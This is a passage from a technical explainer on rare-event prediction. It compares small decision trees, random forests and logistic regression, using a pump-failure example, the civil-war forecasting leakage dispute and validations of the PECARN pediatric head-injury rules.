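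$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{fail}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{ok}}}}.$$

Throwing away 95,000 of the 99,500 uneventful cases would increase this by only 5%. Another 500 failures would reduce it by 29%.

Logistic regression uses all the failures to estimate each weight, while a tree divides them at every split. At a plant a tenth of the size, with 10,000 cases and 50 failures, the four leaves would hold about 4, 6, 12 and 28 failures. The leaf with a 3% risk would have 12 failures in 400 cases, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 5.2%. The cost threshold of 2% lies inside that range, so it would be uncertain whether these pumps are worth inspecting.

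Leaves without any failures are the easiest to misread. If the true risk in a leaf is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest risk that would still produce such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A leaf with no failures in 300 cases could have a true risk of 1%, twice the plant's average, even though the tree predicts 0%. The plant would need 600 cases without a failure to show that a leaf is safer than average, and 6,000 to show that its risk is below 0.05%. The same bound applies to any rule for declaring someone safe, such as the PECARN rules for children with head injuries.

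The bound is too optimistic if CART found the leaf by searching for clean groups. At the average risk of 0.5%, about 22% of groups of 300 cases contain no failure by chance, and a search through hundreds of splits will easily find one. Until new records confirm that a clean leaf is safe, the plant can pull its prediction toward the average, for example by adding 200 imaginary cases with the average failure rate. This adds one failure, so the estimate for the leaf of 300 becomes 1 in 500, or 0.2%.

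A random forest has a related problem ranking pumps when failures are rare. Breiman's unpruned trees split until they isolate the failures, and each tree then votes on whether a pump will fail. If the share of votes for failure matched the true risk, a pump with a risk of 0.4% would get an average of 0.4 votes from 100 trees. Most pumps would get none, so the forest could not rank them against each other. More trees or larger leaves would help, but neither would add information about failures that is missing from the data.

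### How much data each method needs

van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, measured how many events different methods need. They used records from patients with head and neck cancer, traumatic brain injury and minor head injury. They copied each set of patients several times and let a reference model generate new outcomes for the copies. Then they trained each method on larger and larger samples, 100 times at each size, and tested it on patients they had set aside. They called the difference between a model's ROC-AUC in training and in testing its optimism, and looked for the point where it fell below 0.01.

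Logistic regression generally needed 20 to 50 events per variable to give stable results, and single trees also stabilized with relatively few. Random forests were often still too optimistic at more than 200 events per variable, but they scored about as well as logistic regression on the test patients.

Events were least common among the patients with minor head injuries, at 7.6%. The table shows the best ROC-AUC that three of the methods reached on new patients from this group. The outcomes were generated in a different way for each column, because a method has an advantage on data produced by its own kind of model.

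| Method | Outcomes from logistic regression | Outcomes from a tree | Outcomes from a forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.786 | 0.572 | 0.903 |
| Single tree | 0.562 | 0.578 | 0.666 |
| Random forest | 0.728 | 0.579 | 0.916 |

The single tree did poorly everywhere, and more data did not help it. Even when a tree had generated the outcomes, the single tree only matched the other models. Its settings may be partly responsible, because van der Ploeg and colleagues used the software's defaults, and common stopping rules can end a tree's growth too soon when events are rare. When they raised the event rate to 50% by copying patients with events, the learning curves resembled those for the cancer patients, where the tree performed much closer to the other models. The result is therefore evidence against using default trees, but it doesn't show how well a carefully tuned tree would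 have done.

With three features and 500 failures, the pump plant has about 167 events per variable, which is plenty for logistic regression. Engineers who are unsure whether their own plant has enough failures can simulate its case. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* runs separate simulations for logistic regression, boosted trees, and forests with trees of depth 3 and depth 15.

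### Logistic regression with very few events

Ordinary logistic regression can break down when events are rare. Suppose a plant has 1,000 cases and four failures, all among the 50 cases with high vibration. Raising the weight on vibration always improves the fit, because it pushes the predicted risk of the other 950 cases closer to zero, so no finite weight is best. Statisticians call this separation. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) sets up a test of such behavior with health insurance data in which 1.5% of people report poor health. About 22% of its smallest samples, which have 100 people each, can be expected to contain no one in poor health, and a model fitted to such a sample has no examples of the event to learn from.

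David Firth's method, published in 1993, prevents infinite weights. Instead of maximizing the log-likelihood $\ell(b)$ of the weights $b$ alone, it maximizes

$$\ell(b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det I(b),$$

where $I(b)$ is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. The extra term falls without limit as a weight runs off to infinity. With a single yes-or-no feature, the method amounts to adding half a failure and half a non-failure to each group. The small plant's predicted risk becomes 0.5/951, or 0.05%, at low vibration and 4.5/51, or 8.8%, at high vibration. The weight on vibration is then 5.2.

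The drawback is a small upward bias in the predicted risks. They add up to 4.9 failures over the 1,000 cases, but only four occurred. The bias shrinks as the number of events grows.

Penalized regression instead subtracts a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. The ridge penalty, $\lambda\sum_j b_j^2$, shrinks all the weights. The L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j |b_j|$, sets some weights to exactly zero, which also shortens the list of features to audit. The analyst chooses $\lambda$ by cross-validation. With only ten failures, neither penalty lets the analyst determine which of 30 sensors matters.

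### Class weights

Another common response to rare events is to give each one more weight in training. With a class weight of 199, the 500 failures in the pump data count for as much as the 99,500 other cases. The weight multiplies the odds of failure in every leaf by 199.

| Leaf | Share that fail | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|
| Low vibration, normal temperature | 0.05% | 9.1% |
| Low vibration, high temperature | 0.4% | 44.4% |
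| High vibration, normal pressure | 3% | 86.0% |
| High vibration, low pressure | 28% | 98.7% |

With the usual cutoff of 50%, the alarm now covers both high-vibration leaves. But the plant could get the same alarms from the unweighted tree with a cutoff of 0.5%, because the weights changed the numbers in the leaves without changing their order. If the plant mistook the weighted numbers for real risks and applied its cost threshold of 2%, it would inspect every pump, at a total cost of \$105 million.

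Weights can also change which splits CART chooses. Without them, the pressure split lowers the tree's total impurity by 0.0010 and the temperature split lowers it by 0.000003. With a weight of 199, which balances the classes, the temperature split lowers it by 0.026 and the pressure split by 0.003. A weighted tree limited to two splits would keep temperature and drop pressure, and the plant would lose the leaf that best identifies failing pumps. With a weight of 49, which matches the plant's costs, the pressure split again lowers impurity more than twice as much as the temperature split. The weight should therefore come from the costs, because one that only balances the classes can make a small tree worse.

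### Resampling

Resampling changes the training data instead. Undersampling discards uneventful cases at random, and oversampling duplicates events. SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, invents new events between existing ones:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda(x_j - x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an event, $x_j$ is one of its nearest neighbors among the other events, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one pump failed with a vibration of 8 and a pressure of 1.2, and another with a vibration of 10 and a pressure of 1.6, then $\lambda = 0.25$ gives an invented failure with a vibration of 8.5 and a pressure of 1.3.

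In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical data sets with all three methods, each time making events and non-events equally common in training. On average, no method improved ROC-AUC. All three worsened the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The rarest event was low blood sugar in intensive care, at about 1.8% of 3.7 million measurements. The table shows the results for a random forest.

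| Training data | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Undersampling | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.118 |
| Oversampling | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.017 |
| SMOTE | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.020 |

Undersampling raised ROC-AUC and lowered PR-AUC, so whether it helped the ranking depends on the measure. It clearly made the predicted probabilities much worse. Predicting 1.8% for every measurement would give a Brier score of about 0.018, far better than the 0.118 after undersampling. The original forest was not well calibrated either, since its predictions were much too extreme.

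Undersampling harms a model's ranking of cases more when events are few in number as well as rare. In a data set with fewer than 200 cardiovascular deaths, at a rate of about 3%, balancing the classes meant discarding nearly all the survivors, and it lowered the ROC-AUC of logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.65.

The plant can in principle undo the distortion from undersampling by multiplying the predicted odds by $r$, the share of uneventful cases it kept. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that this correction does not work for SMOTE, because SMOTE also changes what the events look like. On a data set with 70 non-events for each event, undersampling raised the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.008 to 0.395. Refitting the probabilities afterwards reduced such errors by up to 66% and barely affected the ranking of cases. But Andersen and colleagues cite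 simulations in which standard recalibration could not fully repair the damage, so it is safer to keep the original data and move the alarm threshold.

Intharah and colleagues take a similar view of SMOTE's many variants. In papers that propose a variant, it beats plain SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that have a winner. Independent studies find that these gains shrink when the underlying model is strong and the analyst tunes the threshold. From a random sample of 300 applications, Intharah and colleagues also estimate that analysts resample the whole data set before splitting it into training and test parts in 37% of cases. Copies or blends of test events can then end up in the training data and make the test score too high.

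### The civil war dispute

A dispute in political science shows how such errors can decide a comparison between forests and logistic regression. In 2016, Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues published *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, which used data on 7,140 country-years from 1945 to 2000. A civil war began in 116 of them, or 1.6%. Their forest had 90 variables, or 1.3 events per variable. They compared it with logistic models from three earlier studies, which had far fewer variables. They fitted these models in the ordinary way, with Firth's method, and with an L1 penalty. The forest's ROC-AUC was 0.91, while the ordinary logistic models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. In a further test on African and Middle Eastern countries after 2000, the forest predicted nine of 20 onsets and the logistic models predicted none.

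Two critiques appeared in the same journal in 2018. In *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, a comment that reuses the original paper's title, Wang (2018) noticed that the area under the forest's published curve was 0.97, not the 0.91 given in the text. The 0.91 came from cross-validation, but the curve came from the forest's predictions for the same cases it had been trained on. The plots therefore made the forest look almost perfect, although it missed a substantial number of wars in cross-validation.

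Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, trained the forest on the years up to 1989, which had 88 onsets, and tested it on 1990 to 2000, which had 28. Its PR-AUC was 0.43 on the training data and 0.07 on the later years. The later score is still more than four times the chance level of 0.015, so the forest had learned something, but much less than one would expect from the training score. They did not refit the logistic models, so this result can't show which method was better.

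Both critiques also found that the posted code did not test the forest on the years after 2000. It randomly drew 737 of the forest's predictions for the original data and compared them with the outcomes of 737 different country-years. The new data file lacked the variables the forest needed. The journal's replicator went through the code line by line and reached the same conclusion. The output file had 737 rows without country names, and nobody could match it to the 19 rows of the published table.

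Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues replied in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018) and admitted two errors. They had drawn the curves incorrectly, and a member of the team had posted the wrong files for the later test and then lost some of the right ones. They rebuilt the test and reported very similar results. They objected to splitting the data at 1989 because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars. They stood by their conclusion that forests predict onsets better.

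Fleisig, Klein and Sun (2020), in *Assignment 2, Replication and extension of Muchlinski et al. (2016)*, reran the corrected files for a university course. The forest again had a ROC-AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for the ordinary logistic models, and it caught 10 of the 20 later onsets. But its F1 scores were no better than logistic regression's.

The forest caught ten onsets and the logistic models none, but this overstates the forest's advantage, because a prediction counted as an onset only if the predicted risk reached 50%. The logistic models never predicted a risk above 11%, as one would expect for such a rare event. Each tree in the forest was trained on 90 onsets and 30 peaceful country-years, which multiplies the odds of war by about 180. Wang found that the forest's average predicted risk was 33.6%, about 20 times the true rate. A forest score of 50% therefore corresponds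 to a real risk of roughly 0.5%, so the same cutoff made the forest very sensitive and kept the logistic models from flagging any onsets. The forest still had the higher ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the cutoff.

### The error that both critiques missed

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, traced the remaining lead to a flaw in how the original team filled in missing data. More than 95% of the values in the later test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. The team filled the gaps in the training and test data together, with a program that also used the outcomes. The program gave countries at war different values from countries at peace, so the test data contained clues to the outcomes, a problem researchers call leakage.

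Leakage of this kind favors forests over logistic regression. The invented values for peaceful years fell within narrow ranges, and a tree can isolate such a range with two splits. Logistic regression has one weight per variable, so its predicted risk can only rise or fall steadily as that variable increases, and it can't isolate a narrow range in the middle.

Two other papers that reported a large advantage for tree ensembles had reused the filled-in data. One was by Colaresi and Mahmood, whom the original team had cited to defend itself. The other was Wang's comment, which reported that boosted trees did better than the forest. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected all three papers.

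| Test | Best tree ensemble, as published | Best tree ensemble, corrected | Best logistic model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, after 2000 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, from about 1988 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang, cross-validation | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Wang, from about 1988 | – | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The forests no longer clearly outperform logistic regression, but these figures don't prove that logistic regression is better, because the differences are small and the events are few. With about 30 onsets in a test, a ROC-AUC near 0.77 has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.1. For another study, with 11 onsets in its test data, Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. They also caution that a test with 95% of its values missing provides little evidence about any model, which makes the first row of the table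 especially weak evidence.

A review of 12 papers on civil war prediction with complete code and data found leakage in exactly the four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. A reader could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone.

### How to run a fair comparison

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg tested different procedures on 2,000 simulated cases with an event rate of 5% and 90 variables unrelated to the outcome. A sound evaluation of such data should give a ROC-AUC of 0.5 and a PR-AUC of 0.05. Cross-validation gave about these values when they undersampled only the training part of each round, but all the scores were too high when they undersampled the whole data set first. Tuning a forest and then scoring it on its training data also gave scores above chance.

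For the pump plant, a fair comparison between a small tree, a forest and logistic regression would go as follows:

1. Split the records by date before doing anything else, and reserve the latest ones for the final test. If the model will have to work on new pumps, keep all the records of any one pump on the same side of the split.
2. Give every model the same features, and check that each reading exists before the failure. One of the civil war papers used the duration of the war as a feature, which is known only once a war has begun.
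3. Fill gaps, select features, resample and tune using the training records alone. With cross-validation, repeat all these steps inside each round, with an inner cross-validation for tuning and an outer one for the score.
4. Leave the test records at their natural failure rate.
5. Compare the models at the same number of alarms or at the same cost threshold, and report PR-AUC and calibration as well.
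6. Include a trivial rival. In one of the papers that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected, simply repeating last year's outcome predicted ongoing civil wars correctly 97.5% of the time, and no model did better.

Testing with a single split date can give a misleading result by chance, as the argument about 1989 shows. The plant can instead train on all records up to a given month, test on the next month, and repeat this for each later month.

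The plant should also count the failures that only one of the models catches. Suppose the final test has 100 failures, and at the same number of alarms the tree catches 80 and the forest 85. If the forest caught eight that the tree missed, and the tree caught three that the forest missed, the difference between them depends on those 11 failures. Eleven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as eight to three about 23% of the time, so the plant would have no firm reason to prefer the forest.

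The plant can sometimes avoid the shortage of events by predicting a quantity instead of an event. Fleisig and colleagues replaced the onset of civil war with deaths per person from internal conflict, and predicted each year's rate from earlier years. Linear regression then had a smaller average error than the forest, and boosted trees were only slightly better. The plant could similarly predict bearing wear, which it can measure on every pump, including those that never fail.

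### Rare-event results from 2026

*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) compares boosted trees with logistic regression on events rarer than civil wars. For forecasts 10 days ahead, the boosted trees had an average precision of 0.0217, about three times the chance level, and logistic regression had 0.0214. At 20 days, the boosted trees had the highest average precision, but their ROC-AUC was lower than that of logistic regression and that of a single feature, the recent trend. The paper did not test whether the differences between the two models were larger than chance would produce.

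It did not include a single small tree, and neither did Andersen and colleagues. One feature's strong performance is still encouraging for small trees, because a tree can use a single feature with very few splits. But a tree would turn the trend into a few coarse steps, which might lose some of the trend's value.

The comparison also shows that results can depend heavily on the test period. At five days, the boosted trees had a ROC-AUC above 0.60 in all five periods and above 0.85 in four of them. At 10 and 20 days, the results for one period were very different from the rest. A plant that tested its models only on a period like that could easily choose the wrong model.

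## How have small trees performed in emergency medicine?

Emergency doctors in several countries use two small trees to decide which children with a head injury can safely go without a CT scan. The trees are called the PECARN rules, after the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network, the group of North American emergency departments that developed them. In five tests with nearly 48,000 children, the trees flagged all 114 important brain injuries in children under two and 345 of the 350 in older children. None of the five missed children needed brain surgery. The trees also flag about half of the children without an important brain injury, so only about 2% of flagged children have one.

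### How PECARN built the rules

A CT scan quickly shows whether a child has a brain injury, but its radiation can cause cancer years later. *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children* (Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that up to one in 960 head scans causes cancer.

*Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries* (2009) reports the original study, which enrolled 42,412 children at 25 hospitals. The children had arrived within 24 hours of a head injury and scored 14 or 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15 (fully alert). Doctors scanned 35.3% of them, but just 376 of all those enrolled (0.9%) had an important brain injury, and 60 had brain surgery. An injury counted as important if the child died of it, had brain surgery, needed a breathing tube for more than 24 hours, or spent at least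 two nights in the hospital.

The researchers built the rules on 33,785 of the children and kept the other 8,627 for testing. They used recursive partitioning, the repeated splitting that CART performs, and grew one tree for children under two and another for older children.

They treated a missed injury as 500 times as bad as an unnecessary alarm, according to *When is it safe to forego a CT in kids*, a 2010 summary for family doctors. By the cost rule from the pump example, a leaf should raise the alarm if its risk is above 1/501, or about 0.2%. The average child in the study had a risk of 0.9%, so a tree without splits would flag every child. The splits therefore had to find a group of children whose risk was low enough not to flag.

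Each rule has six questions, and a "yes" to any of them flags the child.

| Under two | Two and over |
|---|---|
| Coma score below 15, or altered mental state such as sleepiness or agitation | Same |
| Skull fracture that the doctor can feel, or swelling that makes it hard to tell | Signs of a fracture at the base of the skull |
| Unconscious for five seconds or more | Any loss of consciousness |
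| Severe accident, such as a fall of more than three feet | Severe accident, such as a fall of more than five feet |
| Scalp swelling from bleeding, other than on the forehead | Vomiting since the injury |
| Acting abnormally, according to a parent | Severe headache, at least 8 on a scale of 10 |

The signs in the first two rows put a child at high risk, and the other four at intermediate risk. A child with none of the six is at very low risk. Written as a tree, each rule is a chain of six splits in which every "yes" leads straight to a leaf. With a depth of six, it is slightly deeper than a typical shallow tree, but it has only seven leaves, compared with eight for a full tree of depth three.

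Suppose a three-year-old girl falls four feet from a climbing frame. She is fully alert, shows no signs of a skull fracture and never lost consciousness. The fall was shorter than five feet, so it doesn't count as severe. But she vomited on the way to the hospital, which puts her at intermediate risk whether or not she has a headache. The doctor would normally watch her for a few hours before deciding whether to order a scan. If she had not vomited and had no severe headache, she could have gone home.

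If she had been 20 months old, the same fall would have counted as severe, and the vomiting would have made no difference. At either age, a single sign is enough to explain flagging her, but clearing a child always depends on all six answers.

### Results on new patients

The first test of the rules used the 8,627 children whom PECARN had set aside in 2009. *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* (Da Dalt, Parri and colleagues, 2018) lists another from 2014, at one American and one Italian hospital. *Validation of the PECARN clinical decision rule for children* (Lorton, Poullaouec and colleagues, 2016) tested the rules at three French hospitals, and *Accuracy of PECARN, CATCH and CHALICE head injury decision rules in children* (Babl, Borland and colleagues) tested them at ten hospitals in Australia and New Zealand. The largest test, at six American hospitals,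 appeared in 2024. *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, by the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), which funded the test, gives the results by age group.

| Test | Children | Injuries flagged, under two | Specificity, under two | Injuries flagged, two and over | Specificity, two and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN, 2009 | 8,627 | 25 of 25 | 54% | 61 of 63 | 60% |
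| US and Italy | 2,428 | 6 of 6 | 43% | 13 of 13 | 48% |
| France | 1,499 | 3 of 3 | 64% | 6 of 6 | 72% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 15,163 | 38 of 38 | about 50% | 97 of 98 | about 50% |
| US, 2024 | 19,999 | 42 of 42 | 52% | 168 of 170 | 42% |

The specificities for 2009 and 2024 are calculated from the published counts. For older children in 2009, this calculation gives 59.8%, but the Italian guidelines list 58.2%.

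Because important injuries are so rare, even these large studies leave some doubt about sensitivity. In 2009, the 95% confidence interval was 86.3% to 100% for children under two and 89.0% to 99.6% for older children. With the 2024 counts, the intervals narrow to about 91.6% to 100% and 95.8% to 99.9%. The French study had only nine injuries, so its interval for both ages together starts at 66.4%. For the youngest children, the five tests included 114 injuries and missed none. If all five measured the same miss rate, the $3/n$ bound would put that rate at no more than about 2.6%.

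The same bound applies to children the rules clear. In 2009, the rule for children under two cleared 1,176, none of whom had an important injury. Their true risk could still have been as high as 0.26%, above the threshold of 0.2%. In 2024, the rule cleared 2,940 children, again with no important injuries, which lowered the bound to 0.10%.

In this last result, the rule cleared 2,940 of the 5,605 children under two who had no significant injuries and flagged the other 2,665. NICHD misreports this as the rule correctly identifying all 2,940 children without significant injuries. The negative predictive value, which is the share of cleared children who are uninjured, did reach 100%, but this measure is always high when events are rare. Clearing children at random in the 2024 study would have given a value of 99%.

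Specificity varied much more between hospitals than sensitivity did, partly because the patients differed. In the French study, 4.1% of the children had a high-risk sign, compared with 17% in PECARN's test group. A hospital that sees more children with these signs will get more false alarms from the same rule.

### Why a precision of 2% is acceptable

In the 2024 study, the two rules flagged 11,042 children, of whom 210 had an important injury. That is a precision of 1.9%, or 52 false alarms for each true one. They cleared 8,957 children and missed two injuries. According to UC Davis Health's *New study validates prediction rules for pediatric intra-abdominal and traumatic brain injuries*, neither child needed surgery or any treatment beyond hospital observation.

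Scans cause up to one cancer per 960 scans. Scanning all the cleared children would have found those two injuries and caused up to nine cancers, while scanning all the flagged children would have found 210 injuries and caused up to 12 cancers. Scanning is therefore far more beneficial in the flagged group, even though 98% of the scans in that group would find no important injury.

A flagged child also doesn't always need a scan. The French study's protocol was to scan high-risk children, observe those at intermediate risk, and send the rest home. The rules flagged 31% of the children, but doctors scanned only 5.1%, and the study found no missed injuries. The guidelines by Da Dalt and colleagues likewise favor observing intermediate-risk children first, for at least four to six hours after the injury if they are healthy and over three months old.

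Without this option, the rules could lead to more scans, because they flagged 42.3% of the children in PECARN's 2009 test group, while doctors scanned only 33.8%. The rules would have cleared 613 of the children whom doctors scanned, which could have avoided 21% of all the scans. Hospitals would see that reduction only if they didn't start scanning more of the flagged children.

Observation also makes a small tree's coarse output less of a problem. A forest might rank the flagged children more finely on arrival, but a few hours later the doctor knows whether a child has improved, and that information isn't available to any model at the start. The tree is mainly meant to identify children who need neither a scan nor observation.

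Rules with fewer false alarms have missed more injuries. Babl and colleagues compared the PECARN rules with CATCH, from Canada, and CHALICE, from Britain, on 18,913 children with mild head injuries. CATCH and CHALICE had higher specificity, but of 160 important injuries, CATCH missed 13 and CHALICE missed 12, while the PECARN rules missed one. One child missed by CATCH and two missed by CHALICE needed brain surgery.

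### Other models on the same data

PECARN made its data public, so other researchers could try to improve on the rules. In *Comparison of Machine Learning Optimal Classification Trees*, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019) built trees with a method that chooses all the splits together instead of one at a time. On PECARN's data on 42,412 children, these trees missed ten injuries, the same number as the PECARN rules, but cleared 4,364 more uninjured children.

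These totals include the children the researchers used to train the trees. In the validation group alone, specificity was 69.3% for the optimal tree and 52.8% for the PECARN rule in children under two, and 65.6% and 57.6% in older children. If the same differences held in the 2009 test group, the optimal tree would give about 870 fewer false alarms among the 8,539 uninjured children in that group. The differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant, but there were too few injuries to detect anything but a large difference.

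The poster *Predictors of Clinically Important Traumatic Brain Injuries Following Minor Blunt Head Trauma* calls the optimal tree a complicated model at risk of overfitting. The tree's higher specificity on validation data suggests that any overfitting was mild. But the children in the validation data came from the same hospitals and years as those in the training data. The PECARN rules have since held up in other hospitals and countries, and the optimal trees would need a similar test before a hospital could rely on them as much.

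In *Derivation and Validation of a Simplified Clinical Prediction Rule for Identifying Children*, Rowe, Wiesendanger and colleagues (2020) trained logistic regression, CART, a random forest and boosted trees on children without signs of a skull fracture. None of the models did better than predicting "no injury" for every child. The researchers proposed treating a child as low risk if the child has a coma score of 15 and no sign of a skull fracture, which amounts to a tree with two splits.

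The table compares these models with the PECARN rules. The percentages for the first three rows follow from the published counts.

| Model | Injuries flagged | Specificity | Children in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN rules | 366 of 376 (97.3%) | 56.7% | All 42,412, including those used to build the rules |
| Optimal trees | 366 of 376 (97.3%) | 67.1% | The same, including those used to train the trees |
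| Coma score of 14 or signs of a skull fracture | 144 of 336 (42.9%) | 96.4% | 41,487, including those used to choose the rule |
| Logistic regression, CART and random forest | 0 of 91 | Almost 100% | 13,975 set aside for testing, without skull fractures |
| Boosted trees | 0 of 91 | 100% | The same 13,975 |

Rowe and colleagues tuned the four models to minimize false alarms, the opposite of PECARN's priority. The usual 50% cutoff probably also kept the models from flagging more than a few children, as it did with the logistic models of civil war. The models could therefore have scored zero even if they had learned something, and the test leaves open whether a forest or logistic regression with a cutoff near 0.2% would beat the PECARN rules.

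Two other choices make the result hard to interpret. The researchers dropped two of the six questions for children under two, because 36% of the injured children had no answer recorded for whether they were acting normally and 30% had none for how long they were unconscious. For other questions, they filled in missing answers separately for injured and uninjured children before splitting the data. This is the same kind of leakage as in the civil war studies and should have made the models look better than they were.

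The proposed two-question rule is easier to remember than the PECARN rules, but it would put 192 of the 336 injured children in its low-risk group. That group's risk is 0.48%, more than twice the threshold implied by PECARN's weighting of missed injuries against false alarms. Rowe and colleagues suggest avoiding routine scans for these children only after a period of observation, so the group is not equivalent to PECARN's very-low-risk group, who can go straight home.

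### How the rules compare with doctors

The doctors in PECARN's 2009 test group recorded their own estimate of each child's risk before any scan. Other studies have compared the rules with doctors' actual decisions to scan. *Comparison of PECARN, CATCH, and CHALICE rules for children* (2014) covers 1,009 children at one American hospital, 21 of whom had important injuries. *Accuracy of Clinician Practice Compared With Three Head Injury Decision Rules* (Babl, Oakley and colleagues, 2018) uses the 18,913 mild cases from Australia and New Zealand.

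| Children | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN test group, under two | PECARN rule | 100% | 53.6% |
| PECARN test group, under two | Doctor's estimate above 1% | 60.0% | 92.4% |
| PECARN test group, two and over | PECARN rule | 96.8% | 58.2% |
| PECARN test group, two and over | Doctor's estimate above 1% | 64.5% | 90.6% |
| One American hospital | PECARN rules | 100% | 62% |
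| One American hospital | Doctor's decision to scan | 100% | 50% |
| Australia and New Zealand | PECARN rules | 99.4% | about 50% |
| Australia and New Zealand | Doctor's decision to scan | 98.8% | 92.4% |

The doctors' estimates in the PECARN group were correct on average, despite their low sensitivity. Of the 7,688 children whose risk of an important injury they put below 1%, 32 (0.42%) had one. But "below 1%" is too broad a category for sending children home when the threshold is 0.2%, and it included three of the 16 children who needed surgery. The doctors seem to have sensed that it was too broad, since they scanned 27.3% of these children anyway.

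A doctor's suspicion was a stronger sign of injury than a flag from the rules. Of the 808 children whose risk doctors put above 1%, 6.8% had an important injury, compared with 2.4% of the children the rules flagged. A sensible combination would use the rule to decide who can go home and the doctor's judgment to decide which of the others to scan.

How much a rule helps depends on what doctors already do. At the American hospital, the rules found the same injuries as the doctors with fewer false alarms. In Australia and New Zealand, doctors scanned only 8.3% of the children and still caught 158 of the 160 injuries. Babl, Oakley and colleagues conclude that the rules could do little to improve accuracy there and might increase scanning.

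That comparison somewhat favors the doctors. They could observe a child before deciding on a scan, while the rules used only the first examination. The definition of an important injury also depends partly on scans. A two-night hospital stay counts only if a CT scan showed an injury, so a child who never had a scan was unlikely to count as a miss.

### What the rules owe to the data

Doctors can answer PECARN's questions at the bedside, and the study defined those questions in advance. In both the original study and the 2024 validation, doctors filled in the form before they knew the scan results, so a scan showing bleeding could not influence whether they recorded sleepiness or a headache. According to PECARN's data documentation, the variables and patients used to create the rule received the most rigorous checking.

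The researchers also had to find injuries among children who never had a scan. For the 2024 validation, Ugalde and colleagues contacted families between one week and three months after the visit. If four attempts failed, staff searched the child's medical records for a later diagnosis or death. Without this follow-up, injuries in children sent home might have been missing from the data, which would have made the rules look safer than they were.

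PECARN's related rule for abdominal injuries has seven questions, including whether the child has abdominal pain, tenderness or vomiting. In the 2024 validation, it flagged all 145 children whose injuries needed treatment and cleared 3,488 of the other 7,397, a specificity of 47%. A 2026 study shows how the rule can perform when records are kept less carefully.

*Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging* (Tsang, Fung and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to records from 2000 to 2024 at one Hong Kong hospital. The rule again flagged every important injury, but there were only 13, and the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 60.7%. The reported specificity was 97.2%, about twice that in the American study. Tsang and colleagues warn that this is probably too high, because doctors may not have written down minor signs such as a bruise or brief vomiting, and children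 with those signs would then be counted as having none.

The calculation also seems to leave out 13 children whom the rule flagged but who had no abdominal scan. The hospital found no abdominal injuries in them, so they were false alarms. Including them lowers specificity to 94% and precision from 52% to 34%. Tsang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study from Japan in which the same rule had 100% sensitivity and 65.1% specificity.

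## Can better training make a small tree as accurate as a forest?

Better training makes small trees more accurate, but usually still less accurate than forests. Searching for the best tree of a given depth, instead of growing one greedily, raises accuracy by one to two percentage points on average. Correcting the risk estimates in the leaves or adding up the predictions of a few small trees can help further. Many different trees are often almost equally accurate, so the plant still has to choose among them.

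### How greedy growth misses the best tree

CART can overlook two features that are useful only together, like the pump valves in the earlier example. Suppose engineers test a pump 800 times, 100 times for each combination of inlet valve (open or closed), outlet valve (open or closed) and room temperature (warm or cool). The table shows how often the pump overheats.

| | Warm room | Cool room |
|---|---|---|
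| Exactly one valve open | 95% | 85% |
| Both valves open or both closed | 15% | 5% |

The pump overheats in half of the tests whether the inlet valve is open or closed, so splitting on that valve leaves the Gini impurity at 0.5. Splitting on the outlet valve alone doesn't lower it either. Splitting on room temperature lowers it slightly, to 0.495, because the pump overheats in 55% of the warm tests and 45% of the cool ones.

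CART therefore splits on room temperature first. Within each half, neither valve helps on its own, so at a depth of two CART is right in 55% of the tests. A tree of the same depth that checks the inlet valve and then the outlet valve is right in 90%. With a depth limit of three, CART can also reach 90% if its software allows splits that bring no immediate gain, but it needs eight leaves instead of four.

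### Searching for the best small tree

An optimal sparse tree minimizes its error plus a charge for size. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, write this objective as

$$C(T) = \frac{\text{cases that } T \text{ misclassifies}}{\text{all cases}} + \lambda \times \text{leaves},$$

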